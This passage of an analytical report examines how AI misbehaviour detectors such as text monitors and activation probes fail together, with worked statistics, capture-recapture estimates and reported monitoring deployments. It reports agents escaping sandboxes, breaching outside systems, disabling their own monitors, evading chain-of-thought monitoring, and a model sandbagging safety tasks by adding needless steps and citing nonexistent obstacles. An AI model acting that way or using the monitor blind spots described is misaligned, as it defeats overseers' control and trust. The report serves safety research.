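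Suppose that half of the company's harmful transcripts are blatant and half are subtle, and that the detectors' errors are independent within each half. The text monitor misses none of the blatant transcripts and 60% of the subtle ones, so it misses 30% overall. The table shows three probes that each miss 40% overall.

| Blatant transcripts the probe misses | Subtle transcripts the probe misses | Joint miss rate | φ |
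|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 24% | 0.53 |
| 40% | 40% | 12% | 0 |
| 80% | 0% | 0% | −0.53 |

The three probes have the same recall, so testing each one alone could not show which to buy. A probe with lower recall might be the better choice. For example, one that missed every blatant transcript but only 20% of the subtle ones would have an overall miss rate of 60%, but its joint miss rate with the text monitor would be only 6%.

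Testing can also make detectors more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in debugging, which makes each version of a program more reliable but may reduce the differences between versions. A developer who tunes a text monitor and a probe on the same labelled transcripts faces a similar risk, because both will improve only on the kinds of harm in those transcripts.

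### An experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which determined from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on one million further tests and compared the results with a reference program's.

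Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests, according to the reported statistics. They actually did so on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed.

Programs from different universities still failed on the same tests. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 tests, and one from the University of California, Irvine, failed all of those too, so it would have been useless as a backup for the Virginia program. But φ for this pair is only 0.59, because the Irvine program also failed 613 other tests.

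Knight and Leveson traced some of these failures to specific mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson found no fault in the specification that would explain these errors. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. In a questionnaire, the programmers named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest.

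The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs. Some supporters of the multi-version approach criticised the work, and the pair answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), found clear evidence that using several versions brings some gain in reliability, but concluded that the versions cannot be assumed to fail independently and that their actual dependence is hard to assess.

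The tenfold excess over independence was possible only because failures were so rare. If two detectors have miss rates of 30% and 40%, they can both miss at most 30% of cases, which is 2.5 times the 12% expected under independence. High miss rates also make the overlap easier to measure. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that no experiment could justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. For detectors that miss a third of cases, a few hundred harmful transcripts would be enough to measure the overlap, but it is hard to find that many transcripts of real misbehaviour with reliable labels.

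Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce the faults that cause correlated failures. By analogy, giving a second text monitor a slightly different prompt would probably help less than giving it different evidence.

### Pairing an ordinary detector with one that may be perfect

Multiplying two failure rates is unsafe, but engineers can sometimes multiply a failure rate by a different kind of probability. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a system in which channel A is ordinary software with some faults, while channel B is so simple, and so thoroughly analysed, that it may have none. The system fails only if both channels fail, and

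probability of system failure ≤ (failure rate of A) × (probability that B is imperfect)

The system never fails if B is perfect, and if B is imperfect, the formula uses the worst case, in which B fails whenever A does. The dependence between individual failures no longer matters, because whether B has a fault does not vary from one input to the next.

If channel A is a text monitor that misses 30% of harmful transcripts and channel B has a 10% chance of being imperfect, the limit on the share that both miss is 3%. This is an average over what the assessor doesn't know: there is a 90% chance that no harm gets through and a 10% chance that up to 30% of it does. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues explain in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that some dependence also remains in the assessor's beliefs. Evidence that A is worse than expected might be a reason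 to doubt B as well.

An activation probe cannot serve as channel B. Researchers have already seen probes miss lies, so the probability that a probe is imperfect is 1, and the limit is again the text monitor's own 30%. A better candidate is a simple software rule, such as one that stops an agent from sending data to any address outside a short approved list. Careful analysis might show that this rule has no faults, but it would protect only against that one kind of harm.

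### Dependence between text monitors

Text monitors that read the same transcript cannot detect a lie that leaves no trace in it. When lies do leave traces, the monitors may still overlook the same traces.

A study of simpler classifiers shows how often two methods that use the same evidence can be wrong on the same cases. In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained two programs to grade the severity of computer network traffic. One was a random forest, which combines the votes of 500 decision trees, and the other based its grade on the five most similar past cases. On 82,332 test cases, the programs were wrong 19.3% and 19.7% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8% of cases, but both were wrong on 13.4%, or 3.53 times as many. The correlation between their errors was 0.612.

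The factor of 3.53 does not carry over to other detectors. In the invented example, multiplying 12% by 3.53 would give 42%, above the 30% limit. Using φ instead gives a joint miss rate of 26%, so the probe would catch about two of the harmful transcripts that the text monitor missed, compared with nine if the misses were independent. φ also depends on the data. It was only 0.283 when McDonnell and colleagues trained versions of the same two methods to predict which hospital patients would be readmitted.

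The study attributes the high correlation on network traffic to the programs' shared training data and shared list of 30 measurements. Using disagreement between detectors to decide what people should review can miss many errors, since the two programs agreed on 57.2% of the cases the combined system got wrong. The programs agreed on 90.6% of the dangerous errors, in which the system graded a case as less severe than it was. That figure reflects a rule that chose the more severe grade whenever the programs disagreed, which removed most of the dangerous errors that disagreement could reveal. The reported figures imply that the programs agreed on about 41% of dangerous errors before the rule was applied.

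For language models, the most direct evidence comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They started from an existing measure called error consistency, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often independent models of the same accuracy would be:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

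If two detectors have the same miss rate, their error consistency on harmful cases is exactly φ. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to account for which wrong answer each model chose and how confident it was. They found that the mistakes of popular language models became more alike as the models became more capable.

Eckhardt and Lee's model offers one explanation. As models improve, they stop failing on easy questions, so their remaining errors concentrate on the hard ones. They may also be marked wrong together on questions where the official answer is wrong. Suppose that 80% of cases are easy and 20% are hard, and that each of two models fails on 30% of the easy cases and 90% of the hard ones. For two better models, those rates are 2% and 80%. If errors are independent within each group, φ rises from 0.24 to 0.67, while the joint failure rate falls from 23% to 13%. Errors can therefore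 become more correlated even as joint failures become rarer. A developer who assumed that the better models failed independently would underestimate the risk, expecting a joint failure rate of only 3%.

Later evidence on the trend is limited. McDonnell and colleagues cite concurrent research in which larger language models had highly correlated errors even when their architectures differed. They also tested the idea by enlarging their own random forest. On network traffic, its accuracy rose by half a percentage point and φ rose from 0.584 to 0.612, but they also changed the list of measurements. On the hospital data, φ rose by only 0.004.

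Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an even higher correlation between the errors of language models from different companies. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability of "yes" for 568 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The mean correlation was 0.77, and 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models work like a single forecaster with some noise.

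That conclusion is stronger than the figure can support, because the same outcome is subtracted from every model's forecast. Suppose that two people forecast by picking random numbers between 0 and 1, without looking at the questions, and that half of the answers turn out to be "yes". The outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and the random numbers have a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between the two people's errors is

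(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

This is almost as high as the correlation between the models, though the two people share no beliefs. The models forecast much better than random numbers would, and they may well share biases, since all three tended to overestimate the chance of "yes". Spiro could have measured the overlap by calculating the correlation separately for questions answered "yes" and those answered "no", which would remove the shared outcome. The result could not go straight into the joint-miss formula either, because φ describes yes/no misses rather than the size of errors on a continuous scale.

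### Dependence between a text monitor and a probe

A probe uses different evidence from a text monitor, which is a reason to expect their failures to be less correlated. But the same cases can still be difficult for both. A brief lie in a long transcript provides little evidence for either one, and a kind of deception that nobody anticipated may be missing from both training sets.

Language models used to filter labels may also pass their errors on to probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues used language models extensively to filter the labels in FIBS, so a probe could learn to miss the same falsehoods as those models. In their agent tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 both judged which steps served the hidden side task and acted as one of the text monitors. If the judge missed the start of the sabotage, the first harmful steps would count as harmless, and a monitor that also missed them would not be penalized.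 The judge's task was easier because it was looking for a side task known to exist, but the test could still understate shared misses.

The error rates that Kramár and colleagues published for the Gemini probe allow a rough estimate of how often two detectors miss the same attack, though for misuse only. If the five kinds of attack they tested were equally common, the selected probe would miss 16.4% of attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash would miss 11.8%. Both would miss 1.9% of attacks if their misses were independent across all attacks. Assuming independence only within each kind of attack raises this to 2.7%, a φ of about 0.07, because both detectors have their highest miss rates on requests that another model had disguised.

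A correlation this low would be good news, but the figure reflects only the differences between the five kinds. If some disguised requests were especially hard for both detectors, the true correlation would be higher.

None of these measurements compares the misses of a probe with those of a text monitor on real misbehaviour. The FIBS runs come closest, but the agents were following instructions to carry out a side task, and the headline results give each detector's recall separately. Measuring the overlap on those runs would need no new experiment, only a list of which detectors raised an alarm at each harmful step. Goel and colleagues ask researchers to publish their models' answers case by case alongside the overall scores. Doing the same for detectors would let anyone calculate φ.

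### Dependence between a detector and the model it watches

A detector can also depend on the untrusted model itself. A probe for lying relies on the model representing its own statement as false. If the model has no such representation, the probe has nothing to detect, however well its developers trained it. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept that their probes can be only as accurate as the model's belief.

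Their Bird Labs organism shows how much can depend on this, since the probe flagged 94% of its denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of its denials to free users. The scores for the denials to free users still carried some signal (AUROC 0.75), but almost none passed the alarm threshold.

A second probe would not solve the problem. Suppose half of the denials go to each type of user, and two probes both have these recall figures and err independently within each type. Each probe misses 52% of the denials, so if their errors were also independent overall, both would miss 27% of them. Instead, both miss 48%, which gives a φ of 0.85. The probes fail together because they read the same model in the same state. Questioning the model as both types of user would help more than adding another probe.

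The self-report measure also depends on what the model represents about itself, and it did about as well as the axial probe across the eight organisms. The two may miss different lies despite similar median scores, but a developer should check what the probe adds to self-report. On the agent tests, the best probe flagged more harmful steps than self-report did on every agent.

Text monitors depend less than probes on what the model believes. If a tool returns an error and the agent reports success, a text monitor can compare the two, whatever the agent's internal state. A text monitor could therefore catch a failure that a probe misses because the model believes its own false report, provided the transcript contains evidence of the failure. Both will miss the failure when the model has no relevant belief and the transcript contains no evidence.

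A text monitor can still resemble the model it checks. Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge other models' answers to difficult exam questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and this held after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers to be correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. All nine judges date from 2024 and are much weaker than current monitors. The experiment also tested honest mistakes, so it doesn't show that a monitor would overlook sabotage by a similar model. Still, the results give developers a reason not to rely on a model closely related to the untrusted one as its only text monitor.

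### How far activations are a separate channel

Supporters of probes can reply that a model's activations are a separate channel from its text. Training rewards the model for how its text looks to a reader, while the activations are a by-product of the computation. The activations might therefore still reveal the truth even if the model could mislead every reader of its text, which would keep φ low in the cases that matter most.

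*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a theoretical paper, sets out conditions under which this reply holds. Each monitor divides the possible situations into groups and cannot tell apart the situations within a group. Adding a monitor helps only if it can distinguish two situations that all the existing ones confuse. Mahran proves that if the model controls what one channel shows, such as its chain of thought, and an evaluator checks whether all the channels are consistent, the model can hide only differences that no other channel reveals.

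By this standard, asking a model to explain itself in the same text adds no independent channel, because the model also writes the explanation. A log that the model cannot alter is an independent channel, while a probe is one only "to the extent the model cannot shape the activations it reads". Training a model against a detector can weaken the detector, whether it is a probe or a text monitor.

A probe can also miss a difference that is present in the activations. The cat direction, (0.8, 0, 0.35), gives the second neuron a weight of zero. Activations of (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.9, 5, 0.4) therefore both score 0.86, although the second neuron is fifty times as active in the latter. If lying changed only that neuron, this probe could not detect it. Mahran's general result is that a probe can show that a model distinguishes two situations, but equal scores do not show that the model fails to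 distinguish them, unless the probe loses no information from the activations.

The theory deals with which situations a monitor can distinguish at all, but doesn't predict how often a real detector will miss something. A probe could add a distinction that matters in only one harmful transcript in a thousand and still leave φ close to its upper limit. A low correlation on one model also doesn't guarantee a low one on its successor, because each round of training can change both the text the monitor reads and the activations the probe reads.

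## Reports from monitoring systems in use

Companies that monitor their own AI agents see misbehaviour that no researcher staged. Their reports are valuable because a model may act differently when it recognises a test, a difficulty that OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses alongside monitoring. But a company doesn't know how many harmful cases its monitors miss, so its reports of successful detection rarely include a miss rate.

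### OpenAI's four layers

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI described a cascade of four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response. Diario TI's *OpenAI* explains in detail, in Spanish, what each layer does.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes. Layer 1 is a text monitor that reads an agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. Layer 2 is an agent that investigates suspicious cases. It can read the monitored agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment. OpenAI uses one investigator to look for security incidents that need intervention and another to look for behaviour worth studying.

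For sensitive work, layer 3 compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person. This adds a different kind of evidence, because an agent writes much of its own transcript, including its reasoning, but doesn't normally write the network logs.

The text monitor's schedule limits how soon anyone can respond. The system that OpenAI described in March reviewed coding sessions only after they ended. NDTV Profit reports that the text monitor now runs at the end of each turn, and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work, during the training of OpenAI's most capable models and the internal use of its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI plans to check this work at least every 30 minutes.

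According to Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*, OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring would add about 20% to the compute used by the work being monitored, though the figure depends heavily on the workload. That is far less than the doubling that Kramár and colleagues thought possible if a comparably capable model checked every interaction.

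People's attention is harder to expand. The most urgent alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, but false alarms are so common that the company pages staff at night only for alerts from frontier training. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent's activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. If staff missed a page, the company would lose some working time, but the agent would not carry on unsupervised.

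OpenAI uses a version of the system to monitor how customers use its models that are most capable of cyberattacks. This version can pause a conversation automatically and does not routinely send cases to OpenAI's reviewers. An automatic pause, like trusted editing in the invented example, uses none of the audit budget, but each false alarm interrupts a customer's work.

### What the probes contribute

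Some of OpenAI's most important traffic skips the probes. NDTV Profit reports that all traffic from frontier training runs and internal Codex use goes straight to the text monitor "because of the sensitivity of the probes". This could mean that the probes miss too much to screen this traffic, or that they flag so much of it that screening would save little compute.

Elsewhere, the text monitor mostly checks traffic that the probes flag. OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends the text monitor a random 5% of unflagged traffic.

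This sample does little to protect against isolated cases and is more useful for estimating how much the probes miss. In the invented example, a probe with a low threshold flagged 10% of harmless transcripts and caught 95% of the 50 harmful ones, missing 2.5. A 5% sample of the unflagged transcripts would give the text monitor about 4,500 more to read and would include, on average, one-eighth of a harmful transcript.

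OpenAI has published no error rates for its probes, but Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability software, has published some for its own. Goodfire's probes detect signs of reward hacking, or gaming the scoring of a task. In October 2026, the company reported that its probes for Kimi K3 caught 93–94% of bad sessions and flagged 5.5–8.7% of good ones. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, so they may be optimistic. They are close to the rates assumed for the first stage of the invented cascade.

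A probe with these error rates could select sessions for a text monitor to check, but people could not review every alarm. If one session in 2,000 were bad, as in the invented example, only about one alarm in 120 would be genuine at the better end of Goodfire's figures, and one in 190 at the worse end. The same probe would be much more informative during training on tasks that are easy to cheat on. If one session in ten were bad, more than half of alarms would be genuine.

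Kramár and colleagues report that Google runs probes in the public versions of Gemini. These probes target misuse, like Anthropic's published probe system, so they are mainly evidence that a large company can practically run probes on a heavily used product.

### A replay and a live detection

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

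The replay suggests that the expanded system would have caught this incident early enough for people to intervene, but it is weak evidence about other incidents. OpenAI ran the replay itself, on a case it already knew in detail, after expanding the system in response to that case. Diario TI notes that nobody had published an independent check. Even a fair test on one incident would leave the miss rate very uncertain, since a system that caught only one such incident in 20 would still have a 5% chance of passing.

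The incident was also large, which made it easier to detect. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts. A monitor that recognised only one harmful transcript in 100 would almost certainly raise at least one alarm in a set that size, if its results for different transcripts were independent. A 5% random sample would include about 65 of the transcripts even if the probes had missed them all. Both methods would have far fewer chances to catch a single harmful act by one agent. The speed of the alert is more impressive than the alert itself, because the monitors had less to read in the first half hour.

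In September, during a training run at OpenAI, a model exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for its frontier models while it strengthened their containment.

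This is better evidence than the replay, because the monitors had to detect a new incident among ordinary traffic and people had to respond to it. But it doesn't provide a miss rate either. If OpenAI learned of breaches only through its monitors, every breach it knew about would be one they had caught, whether they caught all breaches or one in ten.

Both successes are probably evidence for text monitors, and neither is much evidence about probes. The September breach happened in a training run, and frontier training runs skipped the probes under the arrangement OpenAI described a month later. For the July incident, Henry quotes an earlier OpenAI report claiming that its chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. He also quotes METR, a research organisation that investigated the incident, as saying that OpenAI's own researchers did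 not have access to the main model involved, so OpenAI probably could not replay the transcripts through it to obtain the activations that probes need.

OpenAI also tests its monitors on simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Text monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two related models, Terra and Luna, although OpenAI had optimised the monitoring instructions for Sol. Diario TI notes that the October post contains no numerical detection rates. Without them, outsiders cannot estimate how much harm gets past any one layer, or how much the probes reduce it. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

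### When the monitors are not running

OpenAI was not running its misbehaviour monitors on the evaluation where the July incident began, so their accuracy made no difference. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring as one of several protections, alongside alignment training, sandboxing and safeguards that block actions, but the sandbox also failed in this incident.

If harm is equally common in the traffic that a company monitors and the traffic it doesn't, then

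share of harm caught = coverage × recall

In the invented example, the text monitor has a recall of 70%, and flagging transcripts when either the text monitor or the probe raises an alarm increases this to 88%. The next table shows what a company would gain by adding the probe or by extending the text monitor to all its traffic. The table counts harmful transcripts that raise an alarm, before any limit on how many can be reviewed.

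| Current coverage | Text monitor now | Add the probe at current coverage | Extend the text monitor to all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 79% | 70% |
| 80% | 56% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 35% | 44% | 70% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 70% |

The company would gain more by extending its existing text monitor than by adding the probe, unless the monitor's coverage is already above about 80%.

METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, examined OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. Their exercise was a pilot that tested the system before OpenAI expanded it, and OpenAI could remove information it considered confidential. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the weaknesses they found. It now monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation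 and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic's internal monitors are language models, weaker than the models they watch, which review transcripts after the fact. Anthropic claims in its August risk report that these monitors cover most of its high-risk internal use, but gives no percentage. The monitors read only 0.2% of transcripts from some traffic, including the cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. METR reviewed the report in October and concluded that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of the safeguards.

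A cheap, unreliable detector may help most when coverage is low. Suppose the company in the invented example could afford to have its text monitor read only 200 of its 100,000 transcripts. The monitor would catch about 0.14% of the harm if the company chose those transcripts at random, and about 26% if it ran the probe on all 100,000 and chose the 200 with the highest scores, assuming independent errors and the bell curves used earlier. Even a much worse probe would be far better than random selection. But this helps only when cost keeps coverage low. If coverage is low because nobody has connected the monitoring to an evaluation, the probe won't be running there either.

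The formula is too optimistic if misbehaviour is more common where monitoring is absent. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two internal coding jobs in October in which agents switched off or weakened the monitoring. In such cases the misbehaviour reduces coverage, so a company that monitors 99% of its traffic could miss much more than 1% of the harm.

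*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test its claims about monitoring. The first claim it lists is that monitors run wherever the company uses its models internally, and the second is that the monitors would detect an agent operating outside its developers' control. A developer can check the first claim without labelling any misbehaviour, by comparing a list of everything its models ran with a list of everything its monitors read.

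### When written reasoning reveals less

The later layers of OpenAI's monitoring system depend heavily on the chain of thought, which is becoming weaker evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could detect misbehaviour from the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra in the model card for its September release, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitors with the full context, which see an agent's actions as well as its reasoning, also did significantly worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

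Later reports describe similar results. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests. He adds that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in the models the institute tested before release.

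Developers cannot safely correct misbehaviour by penalising a model whenever its reasoning looks bad. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an experiment in which such penalties failed to stop most of the misbehaviour and taught the model to hide its intent. When a training example sets off the monitors, OpenAI therefore keeps the example and leaves its reward unchanged. This preserves the model's reasoning as evidence, but an alarm alone does not train the misbehaviour away.

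OpenAI reported that its researchers had noticed Astra underperforming on safety and alignment tasks, as thezvi recounts in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. The model added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had created itself. In most of these sessions, its reasoning showed no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

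OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and others as capabilities work. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. Marcus Williams of OpenAI suggests that the model may treat the tasks as suspicious but avoid refusing them openly, so the gap may not come from a hidden aim.

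A probe might have caught some of this behaviour, since reporting an obstacle that does not exist is the kind of contextual falsehood that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes to detect. But OpenAI's probes do not cover internal Codex traffic, so if these sessions were part of that traffic, no probe monitored them.

Even where the probes run, they cannot make up for a weaker text monitor that has to confirm their alarms. The invented cascade caught 66.5% of the harm with a text monitor that had 70% recall. If the model's reasoning revealed less and the monitor's recall fell to 50%, the cascade would catch 47.5%, and even a perfect probe would raise that only to 50%. The network logs in layer 3 do not depend on the model's reasoning, but layer 3 helps only with cases that reach it.

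One way around this is to let the highest probe scores raise an alarm on their own, as in the earlier design with two thresholds. In the invented example, that would catch 77.5% of the harm even with the weaker text monitor. It would also add about 1,000 alarms per 100,000 transcripts, nearly all of them false, so the alarms would be better suited to triggering an automatic pause or trusted editing than human review.

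## Estimating the combined reduction in risk from audits and planted tests

A company that responds to alarms from a probe and a text monitor can estimate how much harm still gets through from its coverage (c), the joint miss rate in the activity it covers (M) and the share of harm that survives the response to an alarm, such as trusted editing or human review (r). (Earlier formulas used r for recall.) The safeguards prevent harm only if they are running, at least one detector raises an alarm and the response works, so

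share of harm that remains = 1 − c(1 − M)(1 − r)

In the invented example, the text monitor missed 30% of harmful transcripts and the probe missed 40%, so M, the share that both miss, is 12% if their errors are independent. With full coverage and an editor that leaves 10% of the harm in each output it edits, 21% of the harm remains. An error correlation (φ) of 0.5 raises M to 23% and the remaining harm to 31%. If coverage also falls to 80%, 45% of the harm remains.

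The formula assumes that all harmful cases are equally damaging and that harm is equally common in monitored and unmonitored activity. It also assumes that both detectors run on the same traffic. NDTV Profit reports that some sensitive traffic at OpenAI skips the probes, so the joint miss rate on that traffic is the text monitor's own miss rate. If the probe in the example ran on only half of the text monitor's traffic, the average joint miss rate would be 21%, and 29% of the harm would remain.

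### What each kind of evidence can measure

Coverage is the easiest term to measure, because a company needs only its own records. The company should count actions as well as sessions. Diario TI reports that when METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitor, it ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could postpone its review indefinitely. A list of sessions with monitoring switched on could have missed that gap.

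Vague statements about coverage lead to a wide range of estimates for the remaining harm. In November, OpenAI said it monitors frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal ones that use tools. If "most" could mean anything from 50% to 100% of the activity, the remaining harm in the example would be between 21% and 60%.

The company can measure r by giving the editor known harmful outputs and checking how much damage the rewritten versions could still do, or by timing how long staff take to stop an agent after an alert. Diario TI reports that, outside frontier training, OpenAI pages staff only during working hours, and that it does not page them at all for internal Codex traffic. Suppose that agents work around the clock, staff respond during 40 of the week's 168 hours, and a prompt response leaves 10% of the harm. If a late response prevented no harm, r would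 be 79%, and 81% of the harm in the example would remain. Even perfect detectors would only reduce that to 79%. This is the worst case, because some harm takes days to develop and a late response could still prevent some of it.

The audit budget also affects r. If reviewers in the example read 1,000 of the 2,033 alarms, r is 51% when they pick alarms at random and 22% when they start with the most suspicious ones.

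The joint miss rate is the hardest term to measure because it depends on harmful cases that nobody noticed. A company can look for such cases in a random sample of unflagged traffic, estimate their number from the overlap between detectors, or plant harmful cases and count how many go undetected.

### Random audits of unflagged traffic

Suppose that a probe passes 1,000,000 transcripts without an alarm. The company checks a random 50,000 of them, the same 5% share that OpenAI samples, and finds none that are harmful. If a share p of the transcripts are harmful, the checker catches a share s of the harmful ones it reads, and n is the number checked, then

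probability of finding none = (1 − ps)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the audit would have a 5% chance of finding nothing, or about 3/(ns). If the true share were higher, the audit would have had more than a 95% chance of finding something. With a perfect checker, the bound is 3/50,000, or 60 harmful transcripts per million.

People cannot read 50,000 transcripts, so a text monitor has to do most of the checking, and s is then the monitor's recall on transcripts that the probe missed. If the two detectors err independently, s is the monitor's usual 70%, and the bound rises to about 86 per million. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 23% of harmful transcripts get past both detectors. The probe alone misses 40%, so the monitor catches 17 of every 40 harmful transcripts that the probe missed. This lowers s to about 42% and raises the bound to about 143 per million.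 The company cannot tell which bound applies from an audit that found nothing.

Even an audit by a text monitor takes reviewers' time. At a 1% false-positive rate, the monitor would raise about 500 false alarms in the sample, and reviewers would have to read them all before the company could say it had found nothing.

An audit by people alone would be too small to help. If reviewers spent their entire budget of 1,000 reviews on random unflagged transcripts and found no harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm in those transcripts would be about 3,000 per million, six times the rate in all the traffic before any detector runs. With 50 reviews, roughly the number that people at Anthropic complete in a week, the bound would be about 60,000 per million.

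To judge the probe, the company also needs to know how many harmful cases the probe caught. The next table gives the lowest recall consistent with the upper bound if the probe's alarms on the same traffic led to 500 or 50 confirmed harmful cases.

| Checker's recall on what the probe missed | Upper bound per million passed | Probe's lowest recall, 500 caught | Probe's lowest recall, 50 caught |
|---|---|---|---|
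| 100% | 60 | 89% | 45% |
| 70% | 86 | 85% | 37% |
| 42% | 143 | 78% | 26% |

Finding no harm in an audit of 50,000 transcripts is therefore strong evidence for the probe only if harm is fairly common. The rarer serious misbehaviour is, the weaker this evidence, and the more transcripts the company must check to estimate the probe's miss rate.

If the audit finds harmful transcripts, the company can estimate their rate as well as bound it. If a perfect checker found three, the estimate would be 60 per million, with a 95% interval from about 12 to 175.

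### Estimating unseen cases from the overlap

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, tagging and releasing them, and later catching a second group. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains the reasoning behind this method, called capture–recapture. The share of the second group that has tags should roughly equal the share of the whole population that was caught the first time. If the groups contain n₁ and n₂ animals, with n₁₂ in both, then

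estimated population = n₁ × n₂ / n₁₂

Software engineers have used the same method to estimate how many faults remain in a large program, and a company can apply it to two detectors. In the invented example, the probe finds 30 harmful transcripts and the text monitor finds 35, with 21 in common, so the estimated total is 30 × 35 / 21, or 50. Together the detectors find 44 different transcripts, so an estimated six remain unseen. Both estimates are correct in this example, but with numbers this small, chance gives the estimate of 50 a margin of about seven either way.

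The method works here only because the errors are independent. With an error correlation of 0.5, the detectors would still find 30 and 35 harmful transcripts, but with about 27 in common, and the estimate would fall to 39. Together they would have found 38 different transcripts, so the company would conclude that it had missed only about one, when it had missed 12. In the extreme case, where the probe flags only transcripts that the monitor also flags, the estimate is 35 and the company concludes that it has found everything, although 15 harmful transcripts have got past both detectors.

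A weak correlation between samples can lead to a large underestimate of the share of a population that they all miss. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) works through a case with three samples, in which a member of the population has a 60% chance of appearing in the second sample if it appeared in the first and a 50% chance otherwise, a correlation of about 0.1. Together the three samples catch 87.5% of the population, but an analyst who assumed that the first two were independent would put the figure at 95.4%. The estimated share missed would then be 4.6%, little more than a third of the true 12.5%. The error remains even though the third sample is independent of the other two.

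Dependence can also raise the estimate. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) notes that surveys in distant places may be negatively dependent, because a person who appears in one is less likely to appear in the other. Detectors that specialise in different kinds of harm would also be negatively dependent. If the probe caught everything the text monitor missed, they would have only 15 transcripts in common, and the estimate would be 70 instead of 50.

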